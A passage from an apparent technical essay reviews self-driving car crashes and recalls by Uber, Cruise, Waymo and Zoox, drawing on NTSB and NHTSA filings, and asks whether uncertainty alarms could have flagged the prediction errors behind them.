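The NTSB's timeline lists object classes and predicted paths but no confidence values, so it can't show whether Uber's networks were uncertain. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The repeated changes of class were a warning sign, like a robot policy repeatedly changing its plan. A detector that raised an alarm at the third change would have done so about 3.8 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the report doesn't include how often harmless objects changed class. If just one harmless object per trip had changed class three times, the same detector would have raised about 50,000 false alarms.

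### Wrong predictions in recall filings

Cruise's software made a different kind of mistake in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when it wrongly predicted how a city bus would move. The bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible coupling, pulled out from a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2023) explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* that the car detected both sections at first, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (Cruise, *why we do av recalls*).

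Uber's software had discarded a history that it needed, while Cruise's relied too heavily on a section of the bus that the car could no longer detect. Cruise had introduced its fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash, and it updated all 300 affected systems within two days after the crash. The filing doesn't mention the software's confidence.

Two Waymo cars failed to predict the movement of a towed pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later the second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

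In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the failure to the pickup's persistent angle, but it doesn't report the path its software predicted, any confidence values, or how the cars responded. The second collision shows that a whole fleet can share a weakness. If both cars ran the same version of a detector that missed the first failure, it would probably have missed the second as well.

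On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction", and is the only one of these filings to call a prediction confident. When a vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped, Zoox's software could predict that it would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi then planned its path around that prediction and could be unable to respond in time when the other vehicle remained stopped.

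If "confident" refers to a score inside the software, an alarm based on that score probably would not have gone off. But Zoox publishes no such score and may have used the word loosely. In the company's simulations, the problem occurred only above 40 mph, possibly because a slower car has time to correct its path after the same wrong prediction. Zoox doesn't say in the filing whether the prediction also improves at lower speeds.

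### Failures after a correct detection

In 2025, Waymo's cars correctly stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while children could still have been getting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to the interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had already programmed its cars to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The updated software sometimes wrongly classified the stopped car as blocking the bus, and the older rule then made the car drive on.

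The software's wrong conclusion mattered because the software prioritized moving over staying put. Waymo's remedy changed that priority. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The filing does not include any information about the software's confidence in its conclusion.

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, from The Machine Record, reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update. The NTSB also opened an investigation into incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. The later incidents may have had a different cause, so they don't prove that Waymo misdiagnosed the first incident.

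The response failed even more clearly during a flood in San Antonio. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). The software had already detected the hazard, so another warning would have helped only if it had made the car stop.

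On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This slowing works like a failure detector with a fallback, since the car responds before the software has confirmed the construction zone.

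All of Waymo's driverless cars had the update by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and that none caused a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

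### Limits of incident records

These records include situations that a test designer could easily overlook, such as a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. The Tempe crash involved a situation that was easier to anticipate, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators said they encountered them routinely.

Recall filings mostly omit errors that had no consequences. An exception is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), in which Zoox describes a car that entered a smoky fire scene in June 2026, braked hard and stopped without injuring anyone. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, but no filing counts the harmless prediction errors made over that distance. The records therefore can't show what share of prediction errors leads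 to failure.

Crash counts can also fail to reveal a weakness until it causes serious harm. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. None of the 37 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

Companies write their own recall filings and give few technical details. Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported" in all four filings described here. It is also unclear from the filings which parts of the software are trained networks and which are fixed rules, so some of the faults may not come from a learned model.

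These documents contain no uncertainty scores from the moments before failures or from ordinary drives, so researchers can't use them to calculate what share of failures an uncertainty alarm would catch or how often it would go off falsely.
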